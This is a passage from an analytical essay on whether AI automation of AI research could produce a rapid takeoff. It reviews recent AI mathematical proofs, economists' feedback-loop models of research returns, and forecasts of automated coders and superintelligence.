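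That is a known tool in an unexpected place, so it counts as recombination on the scale of novelty used for AI methods. It was still impressive. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who spoke of "ingenious ideas", and his colleague Jacob Tsimerman said that he had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. The quick reuse also suggests that the recombination opened a new line of progress, at least on a small scale, which a radically new technique has to do.

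Credit for the main idea behind the Navier–Stokes proof goes largely to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba. Most researchers had been using computer simulations to look for a breakdown. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computer, which he and Córdoba then extended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how they combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow, into one flow that breaks down.

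Their difficulty was the outside force, because the prize problem requires the total force to be smooth. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, much as ever finer ripples can add up to a jagged line. The AI systems appear to have found the missing step, a way to choose layers so that the total force is smooth while the fluid's speed still grows without limit.

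Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI could reply that its agents succeeded where the inventors of the method had not. Both points seem right. The agents found a difficult new component, but people had designed the framework and made the leap away from the field's usual approach. Nobody has tested whether agents could have made that leap, since the dissertation was available before they started.

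There is also a dispute over how independently the agents worked. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been using OpenAI's models on closely related problems, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

A result can also seem new until specialists read the paper. In August OpenAI announced ten results by Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones incorporated ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

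Another OpenAI result seems to owe more to labour than to new methods. In October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

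The other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, has no comparable body of work to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system solved it soon, that would make a much stronger case that such systems can go beyond known methods.

The Riemann proof may turn out to be the best example, but it is too early to say. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, established operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities write of "new ideas" in the proof that mathematicians have yet to explain. Alpöge does not fully understand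 them either. He warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

### Does the ability carry over to AI research?

Some improvements to AI are themselves mathematics. A proof can show, without any training run, that a new algorithm gives exactly the same output as an old one in fewer steps. AlphaEvolve's simplified chip circuit was an improvement of this kind. In October, OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. If the disproof holds, faster algorithms exist for these problems than most computer scientists expected. They may still be useless in practice, because an algorithm that is faster in theory may be faster only on problems far too large for any computer.

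The stronger argument for transfer is that the mathematical results came from broadly capable models. OpenAI says its Navier–Stokes model made unprecedented gains across its benchmarks, including mathematics. The agents also kept going for 88 hours, whereas the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped trying new approaches early. OpenAI's staff helped the Navier–Stokes agents by encouraging groups to try different approaches, moving agents over from other problems and using an AI tool to pass the best insights between groups. But a company could organise a search for new training methods in the same way.

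An unreadable proof disappoints mathematicians because they want to know why the theorem is true. Readability wouldn't matter much for a new training method, because a company could profit from one that nobody understood, as long as it worked.

The main argument against transfer to AI research is that proofs are easier to check than new training methods. Lean can check a long proof conclusively and at little cost, one lemma (an intermediate result) at a time, so agents can discard thousands of bad ideas and build on the good ones. The benefit of a new training method may be measurable only after an expensive run. At $1 million a run, testing 1,000 candidates would cost $1 billion. Small runs are cheaper, but they can miss ideas whose benefit grows with scale, as the work of Gundlach's team suggests. A method that works on one network may also fail on a larger one, whereas a proof settles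 its question permanently.

The agents also received exact questions. Fefferman's description specified what would count as a solution, and people had spent decades establishing that the question was worth asking. No such description exists for the successor to the LLM. Finding one is closer to what Riemann did in 1859, when he connected the primes to the zeros of the zeta function and so created the problem that Alpöge and Claude solved. People had posed the problem in all the cases described here.

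One direct test would be to give OpenAI's unreleased model the open-ended questions that Kirgis's agents failed on, though outsiders cannot do this until OpenAI releases the model. Another would be to train a comparable system on data up to 2016 and ask it to design a replacement for the LSTM.

Better theory could reduce the need for experiments in AI research. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI used a mathematical analysis of very wide networks to work out how training settings should change with size. They tuned a network with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which avoided most of the computation needed to tune the large one. The method covered only training settings, and they still had to train the large network to confirm the result. But an AI system good at mathematics might find similar rules for whole designs, and developers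 could then reject many bad ideas before starting a large training run.

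## Would a ceiling on new ideas prevent a rapid takeoff?

Suppose current methods have a ceiling that keeps them from inventing a new way of building AI. AI systems might still improve a lot in a short time by tuning and recombining known techniques. How much they improve depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next one, and several economists have tried to calculate this.

### When progress keeps speeding up by itself

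Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. For example, if output grows with the square root of an input, the elasticity is 0.5.

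Let A be algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ the rate at which it is improving. Four elasticities matter:

- s is the response of Ȧ to A when research effort stays the same. It is normally below 1, because discoveries get harder to find.
- p is the response of Ȧ to research effort.
- q is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- c is the response of AI capability to A.

If A rises by 1 per cent, capability rises by c per cent, research effort by qc per cent, and Ȧ by pqc per cent. The direct effect of A on Ȧ adds another s per cent. Growth speeds up only if Ȧ rises by a larger percentage than A does, so the condition is

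s + pqc > 1

As long as s is below 1, we can subtract it from both sides and divide by 1 − s:

[p/(1 − s)] × q × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually grows for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. The whole left side is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, growth keeps getting faster, and if it is below 1, growth slows down unless someone keeps adding people or chips. Contrary to what Good expected, even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of making discoveries rose fast enough.

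### Fifteen per cent more research for each point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They treat each extra point as the same proportional step in capability, and past models suggest that c is about 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop reaches a strength of 1 when q is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made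 its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

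These inputs are all uncertain. The growth rate of efficiency comes from a study of pretraining up to 2023, and other estimates range from 2.5-fold a year for large-scale pretraining to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. Research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The value of c depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, but work by Gundlach's team casts doubt on this.

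The fourfold gain is the weakest input because it is staff's own estimate of their productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their gains at between 1.4-fold and twofold. But averaging over 16 points may also hide a rise in the gain per point, since recent points have probably helped research more than earlier ones.

Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on them. The calculations in this table are original here:

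| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Efficiency grows threefold a year, productivity gain is fourfold | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Productivity gain is twofold | 0.28 |

Using the highest estimate of efficiency growth would reverse the conclusion. In a note published by METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

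The same paper gives a second way to estimate q. Older studies suggest that one extra ECI point is worth running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI researcher. If companies spend efficiently, q equals this figure multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running such copies. If the figure is 30 per cent, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on copies to reach the threshold, and if it is 15 per cent, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company has published the share, so this method can't yet give an answer, but it suggests that the threshold is hard to reach while most research money goes on salaries and experiments.

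### A loop below the threshold still multiplies progress

A loop with a strength of 0.56 cannot sustain an acceleration by itself, but it does amplify whatever people add from outside. Suppose that a company hires more researchers and this alone would raise efficiency by 1 per cent. The better AI that results raises it by another 0.56 per cent, the next round adds 0.31 per cent, and so on:

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

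At a strength of 0.9, the multiplier would be 10.

If a company's growing outside inputs alone would triple its efficiency every year, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise that to about twelvefold a year, once the rounds have had time to build up. With a productivity gain of only twofold, the multiplier is about 1.4 and efficiency grows nearly fivefold a year. Progress could therefore be very rapid without being self-sustaining, and it would slow once companies ran short of money, chips or people to hire.

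Better AI also helps pay for those outside inputs, because it brings in revenue that buys more chips, which train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop can run without any improvement in algorithms, so a shortage of ideas would not directly stop it. The loop is slower than one made only of software because it requires building chip factories and power stations. A ceiling that no amount of compute could lift would eventually stop it.

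### If capability stops responding to better algorithms

The simplest way to put a ceiling into these equations is to let c fall. If c dropped from 6.5 to 3, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by 33 per cent instead of 15. If c dropped to zero, no value of q would be enough. Better algorithms would still make a system cheaper to train, but no more capable.

Cheaper systems could still matter, because a company could run more of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how much this can achieve. He defines capability as the share α of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of research that each chip yields on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks. Even with unlimited copies of the AI, research output cannot exceed

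(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the researchers would produce alone. Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another.

Suppose that AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks but will never do the other 10 per cent, which include thinking of new paradigms. If σ is 0, extra work on one task cannot replace any work on another. A laboratory can then multiply its output by at most ten, by moving all its people to the tasks AI cannot do. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, output can rise by a factor of at most about 370. So the ceiling limits research output, but the limit may be very high.

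A large jump in research output would then produce a burst of progress. In the simplest model with a return to research of 1, efficiency is proportional to all the research done so far. If research effort has tripled every year, that total equals about 0.9 years of work at today's pace. If AI then multiplied the pace by ten and held it there, efficiency would rise about 12-fold in the first year, but only double in the second and rise by half in the third. Someone who watched only the first year might well think an intelligence explosion had begun.

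### If AI can improve only part of the process

A ceiling on ideas might affect some parts of AI development and not others. Agents are good at speeding up chip code, where a timer gives the score, and so far have done little to improve the basic design of the network. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two, overall efficiency A follows from

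1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let AI improve only A₂. At the start both equal 1, as if each process took an hour:

| A₂ | Total time | A | Gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | 1.5 hours | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.1 hours | 0.91 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.01 hours | 0.99 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 1 hour | 1.00 | 100% |

Unlimited progress on A₂ only doubles A, because the other process still takes an hour. The elasticity of A to A₂ is A₁/(A₁ + A₂), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 when A₂ reaches 10. The feedback loop depends on A₂'s effect on A, so by then it has lost more than four-fifths of its strength. An acceleration that starts this way dies out, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

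The size of the spurt depends on how the costs are divided at the start. If the process that AI cannot improve made up only 1 per cent of the total cost, the gain would be limited to a hundredfold. So even if we know that AI cannot produce some kinds of idea, we can infer little about the speed of a takeoff unless we also know how much of the cost those ideas could remove.

The spurt also makes human ideas more valuable. When both efficiencies equal 1, a person who doubles A₁ raises A by a third. After the spurt, when A₂ is enormous, the same discovery nearly doubles A. People who can do what the AI cannot would become the main limit on progress, so companies would have a strong incentive to give them as many chips and agents as they could use.

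### If only narrow skills improve

AI may get better at optimising algorithms without its other abilities improving. Cunningham and colleagues call the algorithm-optimising skills narrow capabilities and the others broad, and only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could then keep getting better at making training cheaper while its effect on medicine, business or government hardly changed.

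Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency reaches them. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency (A) raises its rate of improvement (Ȧ) by 1.2 per cent, which is enough for efficiency to accelerate. If the same rise in A also weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the corresponding figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so they do not accelerate. A shortage of training data on practical work could have this effect, because better algorithms for learning from text and code would not supply the missing data.

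A takeoff limited to narrow skills would not be the Singularity that Good or Chalmers described, though it could still produce remarkable mathematics and software. It may not stay narrow, either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise its benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning after training, an ability that many sceptics say is missing. This assumes that an optimiser could reach such an algorithm through steps that each improve a score, and automated search has so far produced nothing comparable.

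### The case that ordinary improvements are enough

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) made the best-known case for rapid progress on fixed hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Their argument starts when AI can do all the work of AI research. Soon afterwards, they argue, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately become much faster than it is today. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on the return to research. Data from several fields suggest that software has improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the return above 1. On these assumptions, the first systems to automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

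The conclusion doesn't require any one improvement to be radical, because a thousand small gains that multiply together count as much as one breakthrough. Its range for the return is 1 to 4. Tadepalli lists other researchers' central estimates, which run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

But the argument assumes there is no ceiling, since a system that can do all of AI research can also think of new paradigms. The historical returns also include the gains from whatever people invented along the way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change to the transformer accounts for about 59 per cent of the gain in language models between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If we leave that share out because automated researchers could never have supplied it, the return of 1.89 falls to about 0.8, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. This calculation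 depends on the long extrapolation behind the 59 per cent, and defenders of the argument could reply that better data explains more of the gain. Still, it shows that a return measured on human research may be too high for researchers who can only tune and recombine existing methods.

Even a return of 0.8 would allow a large burst of progress before growth slowed. Davidson and Tom Houlden examined the size of that burst in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which models the initial speed-up and the distance from present software to its effective limits. If present methods have a ceiling, that distance matters more than the initial speed-up, but it is much harder to measure than a growth rate.

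Tadepalli does not assume that AI can do every research task. He argues that an acceleration lasts only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks that AI cannot, and those tasks limit progress. Improving capability alone means spreading the same chips over more and more tasks. Each return must be above 1, and he estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, so he thinks efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

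This seems to count against the idea that AI will run out of abilities first, but the high figure for capability depends on how he measured it. He used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He assumed that an AI can do every research task up to some length and none above it. He then calculated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. If length is the only obstacle, enough doublings will bring any task within reach. Someone who believes in a ceiling on ideas would answer that inventing the transformer was difficult for reasons other than how long it took. If even a small share of essential tasks is hard in that way, the estimate of 3.45 applies only to progress up to the ceiling.

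### Experiments need chips

Tadepalli's calculation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether extra thinking can replace that compute. More careful researchers might learn the same amount from fewer or smaller experiments. Or progress might need thinking and compute in nearly fixed proportions, in which case a million brilliant automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

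Economists describe the difference with an elasticity of substitution, which here measures how much companies change their mix of compute and labour when relative prices change. If it is above 1, thinking can replace experiments well enough to make an explosion possible on fixed hardware, provided discoveries do not get harder too fast. If it is below 1, experiments limit progress, and an explosion would require discoveries to get easier as AI improved. If discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers could have caused an explosion without help from AI.

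Whitfill and Wu estimated the figure from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58, well above 1, when they counted raw compute, and −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all. The two results differ because chips became cheaper relative to researchers while experiments at the largest scale became more expensive.

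The data can't show which of the two is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. If that ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

In Forethought's reply to the compute objection, Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but they argue that better algorithms will reduce the compute each experiment needs. Their argument depends on small experiments remaining informative. If researchers have to test ideas near the size of the newest model, better algorithms won't allow more tests, because those algorithms also increase the newest model's effective size. An idea whose benefit appears only at scale, as the transformer's largely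 did, would need such large tests.

Scale can hold back capability even when the ideas already exist. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T through

C = min(A, T) × T

With T = 10 and A = 5, capability is 50. Doubling A to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising A to 1,000 still gives only 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If the company then doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 400. If AI progress worked this way, automated researchers could develop much better algorithms but gain little capability from them until new chips arrived.

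The same paper suggests in reply that algorithms may have favoured large scale because companies expected their computing budgets to keep growing and looked for methods that would benefit from that growth. Human or automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that work well at small scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

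### When the easy discoveries run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, add a limit on what agents can find. The comparison with apple-picking that METR used in its speedrun study comes from this work. Let λ be the share of apples low enough for an agent to reach. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, the share left on the tree is

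λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

If λ is 0.6 and nobody has picked any apples yet, unlimited spending on agents leaves 40 per cent of them on the tree. People then pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before the agents came. So a new agent causes a one-time jump in progress but no lasting change in the rate of progress. The next generation of agents can reach higher apples, which causes another jump.

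A project by Andrej Karpathy in March 2026 fits this description. He let an agent work for about two days on code that he had already tuned by hand for training a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy wrote that the improvements were real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that the improvements agents could find in such code at that time were worth between a week and a month of professional work.

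One jump can also lead to another. In a second version of the calculation, the apples make the agents taller. If each unit of extra height exposes f new apples, and each apple adds b units of height, growth sustains itself if fb is above 1. When fb is 1.25, successive gains in height are 1, 1.25, 1.56 and so on, but when it is 0.8, the gains shrink and add up to no more than 5.

Suppose AI agents can make ordinary improvements to AI but can't discover the next paradigm. They would progress rapidly and then stall, however many discoveries remained beyond that gap. If people can make both kinds of discovery, and their discoveries also make the agents more capable, a few human breakthroughs could get the agents past the gap. We can't tell whether the gap exists by watching agents that are still improving, because they would not have reached it yet.

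The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects self-improvement to fall short of a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that self-improvement is real and that coding assistants bring very hard engineering problems within reach. His title compares the process to a copy that loses some quality. If enough of each gain is lost before it helps build the next system, the feedback loop stays weak even when the AI itself is very good.

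### A ceiling that moves

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives such losses a place in the equation. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research the number is

R = χa/h

Here a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, integration and retraining, and h is the rate at which further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes σ for h.) If a is 3, h is 2 and half the boost survives, R is 0.75 and gains fade from one development cycle to the next. If a company raises the surviving fraction to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and gains grow. A company could therefore push R above 1 through better testing and faster integration, without any new idea about AI.

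Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7 on their own, and improvements passing between them add 0.4 in each direction. Their combined number is 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying even though neither company is on its own. A calibration based on one company, like the one for Anthropic, could miss this effect.

Burtsev then adds a ceiling. He sets present capability at 0 and the limit of the current paradigm at 1, and he lets progress get harder as the limit approaches. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, the first takes 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts. Stronger feedback shortens both stages:

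| Boost from better AI (a) | Years to human level | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because no data establish the value of a. The ceiling is in the same place in every row, but the step from human level to superintelligence takes anywhere from 72 years to less than six months. With a at 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings superintelligence about 22 years closer. In the other three rows with feedback, R rises above 1 for a while and then falls as progress gets harder, but most of the acceleration has happened by then.

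The results in the fast rows depend on where Burtsev put the limit. If the current paradigm reached its limit at 0.7 on his scale, no amount of feedback would produce superintelligence within it. AI would pass the human level, perhaps quickly, and then stop improving. In this case, a ceiling would prevent a Singularity, at least for a time, but the limit would have to fall in a particular range.

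The time needed to build each new system also limits the speed of a takeoff. If R is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the gains from feedback can double no faster than every six months, no matter how many researchers and chips the company adds. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle, and training and testing may take up most of it.

A new architecture or training method would raise the limit. In Burtsev's equations this immediately increases R, so a burst that had ended can start again. Progress could then come in a series of bursts, one for each paradigm, separated by however long it takes to find the next idea. If AI systems cannot find it, that interval depends on people, who would be searching with all the tools from the previous burst.

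## How do takeoff forecasts change if a new paradigm is needed?

Few takeoff forecasts include inventing a new paradigm as a separate step. Forecasters usually expect current methods to be enough, or they count new ideas as part of steady software progress. If AI agents can only tune and recombine known techniques, forecasts of when AI will take over coding would barely change, but forecasts of progress after that point could be far too fast.

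### Research taste in the AI Futures model

One of the most detailed forecasts comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues, who also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

1. AI automates coding, until an "automated coder" can replace a leading AI company's whole programming staff.
2. AI improves at research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and can do all the research.
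3. AI improves itself without human researchers, and either reaches superintelligence or stalls until more compute arrives.

In the model, taste is the amount of progress a company gets from each experiment. An automated coder can write experiments quickly, but the company has limited chips to run them on, so faster coding helps less and less. Further acceleration then has to come mainly from choosing better experiments and learning more from them.

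The modellers ask whether better taste alone could make progress keep speeding up. Let b be the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, the next takes about four months and the one after that about three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. If b is 1.2 instead, ten doublings take about 13 years. In the December 2025 version of the model, b was 1.2 in the median case, below 1 in 38 per cent of simulations and below 0.7 in 17 per cent. Takeoffs in the full model are faster than these figures suggest, because compute also grows and better coding still helps a little.

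The model treats a new paradigm like an ordinary improvement. Its estimate of how fast taste improves comes from data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. It also extends the human scale far beyond any researcher ever observed. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment, one who is nine above would get 3.7³, or about 50 times as much. If agents can only recombine existing techniques, their taste might stop improving long before that point, and the third stage might never begin.

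The AI Futures Project updated the model in mid-2026. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves, based on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste. But the tests use verifiable tasks, so they are weak evidence of the taste needed to back an unproven paradigm. The update also makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower, because a company in the model must now retrain its AI before it can benefit from better methods.

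The forecast date for the automated coder depends much less on new ideas. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later update gives a simple check of this date. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028.

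Extrapolations from revenue and from METR's time horizons gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring because the time-horizon method is fragile on its own. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing one poorly known parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In METR's model, AI does 99 per cent of AI research by about 2032. That date could be right even if inventing paradigms is part of the remaining 1 per cent. In that case, research output could rise at most 100-fold under the strictest case of Tadepalli's formula, where extra work on one task cannot replace work on another.

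Kokotajlo finds two limitations of current methods especially plausible: models do not keep learning after training, and they need too much data. But he is not sure that AI needs to overcome either to automate research. A company could train much larger versions of present systems on far more varied tasks, pool what all its agents learn and update the parameters regularly. He expects paradigm shifts soon after automation has greatly accelerated research. This is a coherent answer to the ceiling argument, but it assumes the point in dispute, that faster research of the present kind leads to new paradigms.

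### Forecasts that begin with full automation

Davidson and Houlden's forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts when AI can do all of AI research. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from extra compute. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

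We can turn these odds into a rough test of how far recombination would have to go. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute given by Genewein and colleagues, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain, and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain. The 700-fold saving in matching GPT-2 took seven years, during which the transformer remained the dominant design. A 1,000-fold gain without a new paradigm is therefore conceivable, though getting it within a year would be extraordinary. A ten-billion-fold gain would far exceed any on record.

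Takeoff forecasts also depend heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, then had others review the answers. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he agreed that these estimates are especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable, which would put more weight on dramatic explosions. But his estimates are for all possible software, and agents confined to the current paradigm would reach a limit sooner.

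Feedback from the wider economy could make the result more dramatic. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result also depends on software research being fully automated, although they find that bottlenecks do not change the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

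In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. 董's detailed Chinese summary, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, explains their central calculation. Studies of three areas of AI research put the return to research between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI takes over all the research and returns stay in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months.

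Those returns come from periods when people were free to invent new methods. As shown in the previous section, leaving out the transformer's share of past gains lowers the highest estimate from about 1.9 to 0.8. The same discount would lower 1.2 to about 0.5, so the whole range would fall below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. This adjustment is crude because the transformer's share was measured only for language models. The 22 researchers also say that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating everything could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

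Clark's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) gives a probability of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that he put the chance at 30 per cent by 2027 and based his case mainly on benchmark trends. However, a system could build a successor without any new ideas, by collecting better data, tuning a known recipe and running a larger training job. Clark could therefore be right about 2028 even if every later generation improved by less than the one before.

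### What panels of forecasters expect

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chance of a rapid acceleration from automated research, and how hypothetical test results would change their minds. Their forecasts for a threefold acceleration by 2029 were between 8 and 20 per cent. The survey is now of limited use because it had only 18 participants and predates every model of 2026.

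Progress could accelerate that much without a new paradigm, or even a self-sustaining loop. A loop strength of two-thirds is enough to triple the pace, and the previous section's estimate for Anthropic was 0.56.

The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel expects AGI to take longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These figures imply that experts see only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The definition is demanding, since AGI has to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

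Dates this late leave plenty of time for a new paradigm, so learning that one is needed should change them relatively little. The dates may be too late for other reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If agents could only recombine existing techniques, the forecasts by Davidson and Houlden and by the 22 researchers would be affected most. Both are conditional on full automation, which would not happen, so the forecasts would not apply, though they would not strictly be wrong. The AI Futures dates for a superhuman researcher and for superintelligence would be later by however long it took to find the missing idea, but its date for the automated coder would hardly change.

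### Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

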